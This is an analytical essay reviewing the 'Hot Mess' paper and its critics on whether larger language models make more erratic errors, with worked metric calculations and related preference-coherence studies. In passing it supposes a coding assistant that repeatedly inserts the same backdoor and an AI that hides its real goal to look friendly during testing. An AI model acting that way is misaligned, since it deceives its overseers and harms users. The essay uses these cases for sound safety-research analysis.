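In February 2026, RobertM objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that this emphasis was selective. He wrote that coherence had stayed the same or increased with size in most of the experiments, so the abstract stressed the exceptions. The clearest exceptions he found were an experiment with small models trained to imitate an optimizer, and Gemma 3 on the two exams. He pointed out that even for Gemma 3, error-incoherence dropped with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest. He thought the positive slopes for Qwen3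 "look like noise".

RobertM's original post overstated his case by claiming that coherence increased with size in almost every experiment. A commenter, David Johnston, replied that this was false and that the relationship was unclear. He pointed out that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was more coherent than OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini on some tasks and less coherent on others. RobertM conceded that he had been sloppy and edited the post. However, Johnston's example is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the models come from different developers and differ in many other ways.

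Johnston also thought it was strange to call the end of an obvious trend an "exception". As questions get harder, the effect of model size on error-incoherence goes from a clear drop to a flat or rising line. A rise in the hardest group continues that trend, so one shouldn't treat it as a single odd result out of five. This is a good reply to RobertM's way of counting groups, and it supports the claim that size reduces error-incoherence less on harder questions. It doesn't establish that size increases error-incoherence on the hardest ones, because the trend would look much the same if the drop only shrank or disappeared.

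That requires knowing how uncertain the slope in the hardest group is. Hägele and colleagues show slopes in their plots, but they discuss the Qwen3 trend without reporting a test of the kind that *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* recommends. They admit that the trend is noisy, which is close to what RobertM said. The disagreement is mostly about whether a noisy trend belongs in the abstract.

The paper is inconsistent on this point. One section heading says that larger and more intelligent systems are "sometimes" more incoherent, while the caption of the summary figure says "often". The heading above the Qwen3 results says without qualification that models become more incoherent on harder tasks as they scale, but the text a few lines later calls the trend noisy. A reader who skims the headings and captions will get a stronger claim than one who reads the paragraphs.

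Sohl-Dickstein defended the paper in a reply to RobertM. He wrote that it was hard to judge what "most experiments" showed, because the answer depends on how much weight each one gets. By his count, intelligence and error-incoherence clearly rose together in two of the three settings in the summary figure, the 2023 survey and the small models trained to imitate an optimizer. The third, Qwen3 on MMLU, was mixed. The survey didn't measure errors, so it can't help decide between the other two results, and only the exam results came from measuring general-purpose language models.

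His main conclusion was more modest than the abstract's wording. He took the experiments to show that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors on fixed tasks less incoherent. The results for the hardest questions support this even if the upward slopes are noise, because it is enough that incoherence stays flat as models grow. The same is true of the abstract's conclusion that scale alone is unlikely to eliminate incoherence, at least over the range of sizes tested.

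RobertM went too far in the other direction in discussing the paper's accompanying blog post. The post originally said that making models larger "doesn't reliably reduce incoherence on hard problems", and he wrote that the paper's evidence actively contradicted this. The drop in incoherence in most of the Gemma 3 question groups doesn't contradict it, because those groups didn't contain the hardest questions. His objection works better against the heading above that sentence, which was about "supercoherence", a property that exam questions can't measure.

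In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent", a description from the Twitter thread about the paper that Johnston had already called "spot on". But they also cut the words "on hard problems" from the sentence that RobertM had disputed, and now write that larger models don't reliably have lower error-incoherence. The older sentence matched the exam results better, because larger Qwen3 models did have lower error-incoherence on the easy questions.

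Sohl-Dickstein expected the errors of smarter models to become more incoherent as people give them more complex work, because size does not reliably lower error-incoherence on a fixed task and longer tasks raise it. Whether this happens depends on how fast the work gets harder compared with how fast the models improve. The groups in the experiment are hard or easy only relative to Qwen3, so a question in the hardest group today may be easy for a later model. If people mostly give stronger models the same work as before, the easy groups are the better guide, and there the erratic share of the errors went down. If people keep giving models tasks at the edge of their ability, the hardest group is the relevant one, but the trend in that group is noisy, so this forecast is less certain.

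## The exam results measured again

Hägele and colleagues published the answers behind their exam results, so other researchers can measure the same data differently. Graham and colleagues did this in an appendix to a paper mainly about their own 175-question test. They report the opposite trend on most conventional measures of consistency, with larger models varying their answers to hard exam questions less than smaller ones do.

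They attribute the conflict to how the KL version of error-incoherence handles answers that name a single option. The scaling results for Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 are all based on such answers.

### How the most common answer takes over

Suppose a model answers a question 30 times and picks A 18 times, B 9 times and C 3 times. The central prediction in the KL version averages the logarithms of each letter's probabilities across the attempts. After smoothing, the chosen letter has a probability of almost 1 on each attempt and the others have 10⁻¹², so their base-10 logarithms are about 0 and −12. The model doesn't pick A on 40% of attempts, so A's average is 0.4 × (−12) = −4.8. The averages for B and C are −8.4 and −10.8.

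Turning these back into probabilities makes A about 4,000 (10^3.6) times as likely as B. The central prediction therefore gives A more than 99.9%, whereas an ordinary average would give A 60%, B 30% and C 10%. Even a lead of three answers out of 30 would make the leading letter about 16 times as likely as the runner-up.

For practical purposes, then, the central prediction is simply the model's most common answer. An attempt that matches it adds almost nothing to the variance, and an attempt that doesn't adds about 27.6, the same amount that a wrong letter adds to the error. This is why the shortcut from Graham and colleagues works for single letters. With p_m as the share of attempts on the most common answer and p_g as the share on the correct answer:

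error-incoherence ≈ (1 − p_m) / (1 − p_g)

bias² ≈ 27.6 × (p_m − p_g)

The bias is the probability of the most common answer minus that of the correct one. If B is correct in the example, p_g is 0.3 and p_m is 0.6, so error-incoherence is 0.4 / 0.7, or 0.57.

Suppose a larger model reverses the first two shares, picking B 18 times, A 9 times and C 3 times. Its answers are exactly as scattered as before, since it still departs from its most common answer on 40% of attempts, and two attempts still disagree 54% of the time. But the most common answer is now correct, so the bias disappears and error-incoherence becomes 0.4 / 0.4 = 1. It would also be about 1 if the larger model picked B on 29 of the 30 attempts, because the value no longer depends on how often the model errs once its most common answer is correct.

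The Brier version has no such jump, but the swap still raises it. The variance is 0.54 both times, while the error falls from 1.4 to 0.8, so error-incoherence rises from 0.39 to 0.68. If the variance stays the same and the error halves, the Brier version doubles.

Graham and colleagues illustrate the problem by running made-up votes through the original study's released code. Each row below shows a model answering a three-option question nine times. The KL values are theirs, and the other measures follow from the definitions.

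| Votes for the right option | Votes for the wrong options | Attempts that depart from the most common answer | Error-incoherence (KL) | Error-incoherence (Brier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1, 0 | 11% | 1.000 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 8, 0 | 11% | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 3, 2 | 56% | 0.997 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 3, 3 | 67% | 0.940 | 0.50 |

The model that is right eight times out of nine gets the highest value under both the KL and Brier versions, above a model that spreads its votes evenly. Hägele and colleagues note that the two versions produce similar trends, but greater accuracy can raise both, so the similarity is less reassuring than it seems.

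The KL level also depends on the smoothing constant. For the even split in the bottom row, raising the constant from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻³ without changing the votes would lower the KL level from 0.94 to about 0.76.

### Rare errors can still be identical

The value of 1 in the top row is defensible. That model nearly always picks the right option, so its mistake departs from its normal behavior, and a majority vote over several attempts would remove it. If the aim is to learn what kind of errors a model makes, however rare, it seems fair to call this one erratic.

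Hägele and colleagues write that an error-incoherence of 1 means "every error the model makes is inconsistent". This is easy to misunderstand, because the errors are inconsistent with the model's usual answer but may be consistent with each other. For example, a coding assistant might write clean code on 27 of 30 attempts and insert the same backdoor on the other three. If the possible outcomes are "clean" and "backdoor", its error-incoherence is about 1 under the KL version and 0.9 under the Brier version.

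This weakens Sohl-Dickstein's earlier answer to RobertM that errors made up mostly of variance are less likely to amount to the pursuit of one wrong goal. Most copies of such an assistant would behave well at any given time, as he says, but the ones that misbehaved would all be doing the same thing. Error-incoherence can't distinguish them from copies that failed in many unrelated ways. Telling the two cases apart would require checking how often two wrong attempts agree.

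### A whole exam

For a set of questions, the KL version is roughly the number of attempts that differ from the model's most common answer, divided by the number of wrong attempts. Questions that a model always gets wrong in the same way add to the second number but not the first. A weak model has many of these questions, and they keep its error-incoherence low. If a stronger model answers them correctly every time, they add to neither number.

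The following numbers are invented, for an exam of 100 hard questions.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it always answers with the same wrong option | 60 | 20 |
| Questions it usually gets right | 40, on 70% of attempts | 80, on 90% of attempts |
| Attempts that depart from its most common answer | 12% | 8% |
| Attempts that miss the correct answer | 72% | 28% |
| Error-incoherence (KL) | 0.17 | 0.29 |

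The large model is right far more often and changes its answer less. Its error-incoherence is still higher, because departures fell by only a third while misses fell by about 60%. The same condition applies in the scaling laws for bias and variance, where the ratio rises whenever variance shrinks by a smaller proportion than bias.

Graham and colleagues conclude that this effect alone "can produce the headline scaling trend". Their argument shows only that error-incoherence can rise without the answers becoming more erratic. The data are needed to tell whether the answers did become more erratic.

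### The spread of answers in the original data

Graham and colleagues re-measured the data with four common alternatives:

- Answer entropy, which is zero if a model always gives the same answer and grows as its answers spread over more options.
- Self-disagreement, or how often two attempts at the same question differ.
- Flip rate, or how often an attempt differs from the model's most common answer.
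- Lapse rate, or how often a model gets wrong a question that it usually gets right.

Entropy, self-disagreement and flip rate don't depend on which option is correct, so all three stay the same if the shares of A and B in the earlier example are swapped.

For each model family, the re-analysis used the 20% of MMLU questions on which the largest model reasoned longest. On these questions, the original error-incoherence measure is higher for the largest model than for the smallest in Qwen3 and Gemma 3, but all four alternative measures are lower for the largest model in every family, including Llama 3. The result is the same on GPQA, both for the whole exam and for its hardest 20%.

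The four measures all summarize the same vote counts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent measures would be. A model that concentrates its answers on one option will usually improve on entropy, self-disagreement and flip rate together. The lapse rate adds a little more evidence because it fell as models grew, despite an effect that should have raised it. Larger models usually get more questions right, including some that they only just manage, and these borderline questions should push the lapse rate up.

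The re-analysis's result is also more convincing because of how it selects hard questions. Like the original study, it sorts questions by the length of the largest model's reasoning. This should make that model look more erratic than the smaller models in its family, but its answers still vary less.

Graham and colleagues report only the direction of the change between the smallest and largest models, with no significance test. Part of the drop in spread may also result from higher accuracy, as part of the rise in error-incoherence does. Once a model is right most of the time, further improvement leaves less room for its answers to differ. The alternative measures show that larger models are less erratic on these questions, but they don't show that consistency grows with size independently of accuracy.

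Both papers find that larger models give less scattered answers on hard questions, but they differ over whether to divide the scatter by the total error, so "the opposite trend" overstates their disagreement. For single-letter answers, the flip rate is the KL variance divided by 27.6, and self-disagreement is practically the Brier variance. Two of the four alternatives are therefore the numerator of a fraction that Hägele and colleagues had already computed. They also report that variance falls with model size on the hardest Qwen3 questions, but more slowly than bias.

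Graham and colleagues also simplify the paper they criticize. They write that it claims coherence degrades with model size, but its abstract says the effect of size depends on the experiment. In its exam results, error-incoherence falls with size on easy questions.

### What remains of the original result

On the hardest questions, departures from their usual answer accounted for a larger share of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models' error, although the Qwen3 trend is noisy. This matters for catching mistakes because asking again can expose an answer the model rarely gives but not one it always gives.

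For these exams, the re-analysis rules out the most natural reading of "larger models are more incoherent", which is that larger models behave more erratically. It also changes the answer to whether models become more consistent only on tasks they find easy, because measures that ignore the answer key show them becoming more consistent on the hard questions too, though apparently more slowly.

The claim that error-incoherence allows a clean comparison between models of different ability is harder to defend. Hägele and colleagues describe the ratio in the paper as "a comparable measure across error levels", and write in their blog post that it "disentangles error type and error rate". This is partly true, since two models with equal accuracy can have very different values. But when accuracy differs, as it nearly always does between a small model and a large one, the ratio reflects changes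 in both the type and the rate of error. On a question with one tempting wrong option, accuracy alone determines the ratio, so the two can't be separated.

Hägele and colleagues don't appear to have replied to the re-analysis. Their closest response came in February, when Sohl-Dickstein argued in the discussion under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that critics were confusing the overall error rate with the contribution of variance to it. He wrote that AI companies work very hard to reduce the error rate but put no meaningful pressure on how it divides into bias and variance. On a multiple-choice exam, however, reducing the error rate can itself change that division. If training moves the correct answer from a model's second choice to its first, all of the model's remaining error on that question counts as variance.

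The criticism is much weaker against the finding that errors are more erratic on questions with longer reasoning. Models are less accurate on those questions, which should lower error-incoherence, but Hägele and colleagues found that it was higher. Also, the main results for the commercial models used stated probabilities, and the approximations for single letters don't apply to those.

The effect of accuracy also doesn't explain why error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions. Some of the larger models' errors on those questions must have been persistent enough to outweigh that effect.

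### Correct answers that the exam marks as wrong

Some of those persistent errors may be correct answers to questions whose official answers are wrong. A model that keeps giving the true answer to such a question looks biased. Hägele and colleagues assume that there are no such questions, but there is good evidence that MMLU contains some. Neither paper tests for the problem, so its effect on the exam results is an inference.

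Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 randomly chosen questions from each of the exam's 57 subjects. Aryo Pradipta Gema, who led that work, is also the second author of the hot mess paper. From these 5,700 questions, the researchers estimated that 6.49% of MMLU is faulty in some way:

| Fault | Estimated share of MMLU |
|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% |
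| More than one correct option | 1.54% |
| Wrong official answer | 1.42% |
| No correct option | 0.62% |
| Unclear options | 0.44% |

The estimates give more weight to subjects with more questions. Hägele and colleagues used 100 questions per subject, though not necessarily the ones the experts checked, so the unweighted count is a better guide to their exam. The experts found a wrong official answer in 107 of the 5,700 questions, or 1.9%. About half of the 107 were in two subjects, with 33 in virology and 21 in college chemistry.

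This is close to the rate assumed in the earlier example of 1,000 easy questions, where error-incoherence fell from 0.75 to 0.33 because the large model made almost no real mistakes.

Strong models lose many marks on faulty questions. Gema and colleagues report that the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, scored 57% on the 100 virology questions but 93% on the 43 that had no faults. It ranked 16th among the models compared on the full set and joint first on the sound questions. These scores don't show whether it would give the same answers over many attempts, but a model that knows the material probably would.

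A model has no access to the answer key, so a wrong key doesn't affect how long it reasons. Sorting by reasoning length should therefore place questions with wrong keys according to their real difficulty, and many of them are easy. Gema and colleagues note that wrong keys in virology often belong to relatively simple questions, such as recognizing the description of a pandemic.

A model *can* notice when a question has two correct options or none. It may then reason for longer and choose different options on different attempts, which would add variance to the hard groups. If so, faulty questions would lower error-incoherence on easy questions and raise it on hard ones, which resembles the pattern that Hägele and colleagues report. How much of that pattern faulty questions explain is unknown, and the effect could be small.

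Some models may also have learned the official answers, including wrong ones. Gema and colleagues found that models sometimes scored at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones in professional law and formal logic. They suggest that the models had memorized the questions during training. A model that repeats a memorized wrong answer is marked correct, so the question adds nothing to its measured bias.

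A fairly simple check could separate wrong answer keys from real misconceptions. Gema and colleagues have published their annotations, so one could drop the faulty questions from the exam data and recompute error-incoherence for the easy groups. If error-incoherence still fell with model size, the larger models' persistent errors would be real. Entropy, self-disagreement and flip rate don't need this correction because they don't depend on the official answer.

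## Small models trained to imitate an optimizer

When a model keeps giving the same wrong answer on an exam, the cause could be a mistake in the answer key, a gap in its knowledge, or a fault it acquired in training. Hägele and colleagues also ran an experiment that avoids this ambiguity by training their own small models on an artificial task whose correct objective they knew exactly.

An optimizer is a procedure that changes something step by step to minimize or maximize a score, called the objective. A good one works on the right objective and makes reliable progress. A model might learn to make reliable progress before it learns the right objective, which would make it effective at the wrong thing, or it might learn the objective first and pursue it badly. Hägele and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes to see which comes first as models get larger, not which comes first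 during training.

### A walk to the bottom of a valley

The score in this experiment is a quadratic function:

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

Here x is a position described by four numbers, b is the lowest point, and the matrix A determines how sharply the function curves upward in each direction. Hägele and colleagues generated A at random with a condition number of 50, so the function curves 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another. In two dimensions, such a function would look like a valley about seven times as long as it is wide. These valleys are awkward for optimizers because the steepest way down usually points across the valley instead of along it.

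The researchers wrote an ordinary optimizer by hand. It started at a random point and took 4,096 steps, each a distance of 0.005 in the steepest downhill direction. They recorded 20,000 of these trajectories, about 80 million steps, and set aside a tenth for testing.

They then trained transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, to predict the optimizer's next step from its current position. The models read and wrote each number as seven text tokens: a sign, an exponent and five digits. For example, 0.5 became "+150000". Each 56-token sequence contained a position and the step that followed it. The models were never given the function's value or the location of the lowest point. The smallest had about 47,000 parameters and the largest about 5 million, less than 1/6,000 the size of the largest Qwen3 model in the exam experiments.

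During training, the models always predicted from positions that the real optimizer had visited. In the test, each model's errors carried over into its later predictions. The model predicted a step, the software added the step to the position, and the model predicted again from there, 2,048 times in a row. Hägele and colleagues repeated this from 4,096 starting points for each model.

### Bias fell faster than variance

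The loss on single predictions fell as a power of the number of parameters, as it does in large language models. To see how well the models did over whole runs, Hägele and colleagues looked at where the runs ended. If x̄ is the average of a model's 4,096 final positions, the two parts of its error are

bias² = (x̄ − b)ᵀ A (x̄ − b)

variance = average of (x − x̄)ᵀ A (x − x̄)

Bias is the distance from the average end point to the lowest point, and variance is the scatter of the end points around their average. Both are weighted by the matrix A, so misses in the steep directions count more. Bias² plus variance equals twice the average value of f at the end points, so the total error measures how badly the runs failed to minimize f.

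Larger models had lower bias and variance, but bias fell much faster than variance, so error-incoherence rose with size. It also rose during the runs for every model. In the smaller models it levelled off at a lower value, because they eventually could no longer follow the correct path and stalled, which reduced their variance.

This lower plateau is little evidence that a model is good, because a model that gets stuck in the same wrong region from most starting points also has low error-incoherence. Its end points are close together but far from the target, so its error is large. In an example from a single starting point, larger models followed the hand-coded optimizer for longer, and the match eventually became almost perfect.

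Hägele and colleagues concluded that the models learn the correct objective faster than they learn to keep a long sequence of actions on course. In their blog post, they describe the experiment as essentially training a "mesa-optimizer", a trained model that itself carries out optimization. This description may overstate what the models learned, which was which step follows which position. A model can learn that without representing any objective.

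### Every run from the same point is identical

The models in this experiment used greedy decoding, which means they always chose the most probable token. A model started twice from the same point would therefore take the same 2,048 steps both times.

The variance Hägele and colleagues report here comes entirely from differences between starting points, whereas on the exams it came from repeated attempts at the same question. If they had repeated runs from the same starting point here, they would have found no variance, and error-incoherence would have been 0 for every model.

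This choice is defensible. The correct destination is the same from every starting point, so the starting point could be treated as incidental, like the worked examples that varied between exam prompts. But the starting point also determines how far a run has to travel, which can raise error-incoherence even if the optimizer never makes a mistake.

Suppose there is only one dimension, with the lowest point at 0. A flawless optimizer that moves 1 unit per step runs twice, once from 3 and once from 5.

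| Steps taken | Positions | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 and 5 | 16 | 1 | 17 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |

Error-incoherence rises from 0.06 to 0.50 even though every step is correct. The average of the two runs gets closer to the target, while the gap between them stays the same.

The table can also represent two imperfect models, a small one that stalls after two steps and a larger one that stalls after three. The larger model has less error and a quarter of the small model's bias², but its variance is no lower. This resembles the published result, even though the larger model has only gone further along the same path.

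The example relies on the starting points lying mostly to one side of the lowest point. If they surrounded it evenly, their average position would be the lowest point itself, so all of the error would be variance from the beginning and error-incoherence would start at 1. Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence rose during the runs, so it can't have started at 1, and the starting points presumably weren't evenly balanced.

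A related problem occurs at the end of a successful run. Every step of the hand-coded optimizer has the same length, so it keeps stepping back and forth across the lowest point instead of settling there. Runs from different starting points would finish on different sides, and their average would be very close to the target, so nearly all of the tiny remaining error would be variance. A perfect imitator could therefore have an error-incoherence close to 1, and models would approach that value as they got better at the task.

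It is hard to know how much of the result these effects explain, since the real task has four dimensions and the larger models did make imitation errors. A simple baseline would be to run the hand-coded optimizer from the same 4,096 points and split its error into bias and variance in the same way. This would show how much of the rise remains without imitation errors.

The objection to the exam results in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* concerns single-letter answers, so it doesn't apply to these models, which output steps written as digits. But both experiments share a weakness, because a model can score as more incoherent simply by becoming more accurate.

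Sohl-Dickstein counted this experiment among the settings where error-incoherence clearly rises with intelligence, but it didn't measure variation between attempts at the same task.

### Inability or a wrong aim

RobertM raised a different objection, that bias from a lack of ability is not the same as bias from a lack of "propensity", by which he seems to have meant a disposition to do the right thing. The small models erred because they were too small to follow the path, not because they were pursuing some other goal. He concluded that the result is almost no evidence about superintelligent AIs whose misalignment might be dangerous.

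Sohl-Dickstein replied that he found the distinction confusing. He wrote that a propensity is a tendency to behave in a particular way, and that a lack of ability could cause such a tendency. He asked whether RobertM meant something more like intention.

He is right that the measurement doesn't depend on the cause of the errors, but that is also what RobertM was complaining about. Bias would be high both for a model that always fails at the same step and for one that consistently pursues the wrong goal. Greater capability would help the first model succeed, but it would help the second reach the wrong goal sooner. When bias falls with model size in this experiment, it may only mean that the larger models fail less often in the first way.

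A further test could partly separate the two cases by starting a small model at the correct lowest point. If the model moved toward the same wrong place from there and from every other direction, that place would at least function as a target. If the model stayed wherever it was put, it would just be stuck.

David Johnston thought RobertM had failed to engage with the main finding, that bias drops faster than variance. He wasn't sure the experiment was a great test of whether models first learn the right targets or first become good general-purpose optimizers, but he broadly took it as evidence that they learn the right targets first. He said the open question was how strong that evidence is.

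His reasoning started from a common worry about advanced AI, that a system will become generally competent faster than it learns what it should be doing. Such a system would usually know the best way to reach its wrong objective, so its errors would be mostly bias, meaning it would fail in the same direction each time. If bias instead shrinks faster than the rest of the error as models improve, that weakens the case for the worry at least slightly.

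RobertM answered that he expected both bias and variance to fall as models become more powerful, but wasn't confident about which would fall faster. He thought either outcome was compatible with an AI that hides its real goal and looks "incoherent" but friendly during testing. The synthetic experiment can't test that possibility, because its models only map positions to steps and can't hide a goal.

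The other half of the finding, that reliable pursuit comes later, can also be explained without aims. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) studied behavior cloning, which trains a network to copy recorded actions. They found that small random fluctuations from the training algorithm barely changed how well a network predicted single actions but caused sharp swings in its performance over many steps. Each action affects the next situation, so small differences grow in an unstable system.

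Block and colleagues reduced the problem considerably, in both control tasks and language generation, by averaging the network's parameters over successive training updates. This changes neither the objective nor the size of the network. Some of the unreliability that Hägele and colleagues measured might therefore come from how they trained the models, and repeating the experiment with averaged parameters would be an easy way to check.

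Such errors probably do less harm in the valley than in the systems in that study. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023), a theoretical analysis of transformers that carry out gradient descent internally, found that small errors add up linearly over the steps when the function is convex (shaped like a single bowl). When it isn't, they can grow exponentially, because a slight deviation may lead to a completely different path. The quadratic function is convex, but the analysis doesn't cover steps of fixed length, so it doesn't guarantee linear growth here. Still, a run that strays in this valley can recover by going downhill from wherever it is. Many practical tasks don't allow this kind of recovery, so variance might be a bigger problem there.

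### With only one objective to learn

Johnston's argument would be stronger if the models could realistically have learned a wrong target. He mentioned an agent in a platform game that learned to travel right instead of pursuing a coin. If the coin is always at the right end during training, both objectives earn the same reward, and the agent can learn either one. In the valley, all the recorded steps come from one rule applied to one function, and they lead to one place. A model that fits them well has no rival objective to learn, so it isn't surprising that the larger models ended up closer to the correct target on average.

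The design also excludes mistakes in the objective itself. Hägele and colleagues split bias into two parts: the average deviation of the model's behavior from its training objective, and the deviation of that objective from the one its developers intended. They believe the second part was not meaningful in any of their tasks. In this experiment, they chose the lowest point themselves and measured error from it.

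If the objective were badly chosen, the same skill at imitation would produce the opposite trend. Suppose the training trajectories led to a point away from the intended one. A small model would miss both points, often in different ways from different starts. A very good imitator would reach the wrong point almost every time, so nearly all of its error would be bias, and error-incoherence would fall toward 0 as models improved. Hägele and colleagues expect this too, and worry that the bias from a poorly specified objective would come to dominate as other errors shrink.

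The experiment therefore measures only how the end points of small imitators spread around a correct target as the models become about a hundred times larger. It weakly supports the idea that the average run improves before all the runs become reliable, and the missing baseline makes even that uncertain. Testing whether models acquire the right goal before they become competent would require training them on examples that fit two different goals, then checking at each size which goal they pursue when the two require different actions.

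## Preferences and stated positions

Some questions require little knowledge, such as which of two gifts a model would rather receive or whether it is fine to drive after four beers. Almost any current model can understand and answer them, so if larger models become more consistent on easy tasks, the effect should appear here. Many have no official answer, so researchers look for contradictions instead of calculating error-incoherence. Whether larger and newer models contradict themselves less depends heavily on what counts as a contradiction.

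### Choices that fit a scale of values

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models thousands of choices between two outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Models could reply only "A" or "B". The researchers asked about each pair in both orders and combined the replies into a probability that the model would choose one outcome over the other. The 500 outcomes form almost 125,000 pairs, so they asked about only some of them, concentrating on pairs where the model seemed not to strongly prefer either outcome.

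They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. It gives every outcome an average value μ and a variance σ², and predicts the choices as follows:

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between two outcomes into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the first outcome about 84% of the time. A function like this can't fit circular choices well, such as choosing a parrot over a kayak, a kayak over a horse and a horse over a parrot.

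The fit improved steadily with scale. Larger models also had more decisive preferences, and in the largest ones, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples were circular, with the model preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Another test used uncertain outcomes, such as a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028. A consistent agent should value such an outcome at roughly the average of its values for the possible winners, weighted by their chances. The gap between the model's value for the outcome and this average shrank as models became more capable, and its correlation with MMLU score was −0.68.

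Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found a similar trend when models had to act on their choices. They showed 20 models pairs of questions, mostly from Quora, and each model had to answer the one it picked. Circular choices became rarer as models scored higher on a general capability index (r = −0.67).

Both studies compare models that come from many developers and differ in age and training as well as in size. They suggest that more capable models have more orderly preferences, but not that adding parameters causes this.

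### When a model has no preference

A forced-choice test has no option for indifference. If a model is indifferent between three outcomes and picks at random from each pair, its three choices can come out in eight equally likely ways. Two of these are cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. A quarter of such triples will therefore look contradictory, even though answering "no preference" to all three questions would have been consistent. Fewer cycles in larger models could mean that their values are better organized, or only that they are less often indifferent.

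An indifferent model can also appear to have a firm ranking if something trivial breaks the tie the same way each time. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested the same model on the same 11 countries using two rating scales. GPT-4o valued lives unequally on a four-point scale that forced it to favor one country, but it chose "no preference" in every comparison on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. Graham and colleagues suggest that weak cues, such as what a model associates with a country's name, may influence its answers when it has no real preference.

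The neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o values all lives equally. It may have answered "no preference" because that is the safe answer, and Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model may deny favoring a country when asked outright. Still, a ranking that disappears when the model can answer "no preference" is weak evidence of a value system. The experiment tested only one model, so it can't show whether indifference explains the trend with scale.

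The order of the options causes a related problem, because a model that always picks the first option will also produce circles a quarter of the time if the order is random. Several of the models Wang and colleagues tested had a strong bias of this kind. Without those models, the correlation between capability and circles on the Quora questions fell to −0.60, and a rank-based version was no longer statistically significant (−0.43, p = 0.13). In a second experiment, where models chose between workplace tasks, the same exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

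Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models, because circular preferences are incoherent whether they come from order bias or from muddled values. That is reasonable, but a model that always picks the first option will make the same choice every time it sees the same prompt. This fault is systematic rather than erratic, so its disappearance in stronger models is little evidence of how much their answers vary between attempts. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) also reports a clear distinction between coherence about economic content and invariance to features that should make no economic difference.

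### Improving one of the options

An agent that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) used this principle to test whether the preferences in *Utility Engineering* hold up when the options change slightly. The researchers took 146 of its outcomes and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write three better and three worse versions of each, which formed a seven-rung ladder with the original. GPT-5.5 then checked the ladders, partly by trying to put the rungs in order, and the researchers kept the 100 that passed.

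The model then chose between each rung and each of 30 fixed statements from elsewhere in the collection, 20 times per pair, with the order of the options reversed in half of the trials. If a model is coherent, its rate of choosing the ladder's statement should never fall as the statement improves. A ladder passes against a given statement only if this holds across all seven rungs, so it fails if the model chooses any rung even one time fewer out of 20 than the rung below it.

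The average pass rate across 16 model configurations was 59.5%. The table shows the models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning before answering.

| Model | Pass rate, reasoning off | Pass rate, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
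| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Within the GPT-5.4 family, the mid-sized model did best in both columns. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, passed 60.0% of the time, slightly more often than the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not emerge from capability and that reasoning helps more than size. Reasoning helped in five of the six pairs but made GLM-4.5 less consistent.

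When the models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 91% to 99% of the time, so the failures don't come from an inability to tell which rung is better. A model could choose the fifth rung over the fourth, the fourth over some other statement, and that statement over the fifth.

Such a reversal is more serious if the model held each preference strongly, but the test can easily exaggerate that strength. Ajayi and colleagues describe the models as committing decisively because their choices were nearly always the same across trials. But they ran the models at temperature 0, which makes the software pick the most probable token every time. Suppose a model gives the fourth rung a 52% chance of beating the other statement and the fifth rung a 49% chance, whichever option comes first. At temperature 0, the fourth rung would win all 20 trials and the fifth would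 win none. A tiny inconsistency in a nearly indifferent model would look like a complete reversal.

The test can also be too lenient, because a flat curve passes. A model that always picks option A would choose the ladder's statement in exactly half of the trials on every rung, so it would pass every time without having any preference. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate of any model with reasoning on, but its curves were notably flat. A statistical test found a significant trend across the rungs in only 58% of its comparisons, the lowest share of all the configurations. Some of its apparent coherence may therefore come from ignoring the edits.

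The models do much better on other measures of the same data. Fitted curves that never fall accounted for 93% of the variation in win rates on average, and knowing the rung helped predict choices the researchers had held back. The contrast was most extreme for the base version of GLM-4.5, which was not trained as an assistant. It passed the strict test only 10.1% of the time, yet the rung helped predict its choices on 99% of the ladders.

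These results are compatible with the improving fit in *Utility Engineering*, because a utility function can predict most choices between very different outcomes while getting many close comparisons wrong. Ajayi and colleagues show that the fitted preferences are unreliable under small edits, even in the strongest models they tested. Their evidence about size is weaker, since it comes mainly from three versions of GPT-5.4. They also point out that developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

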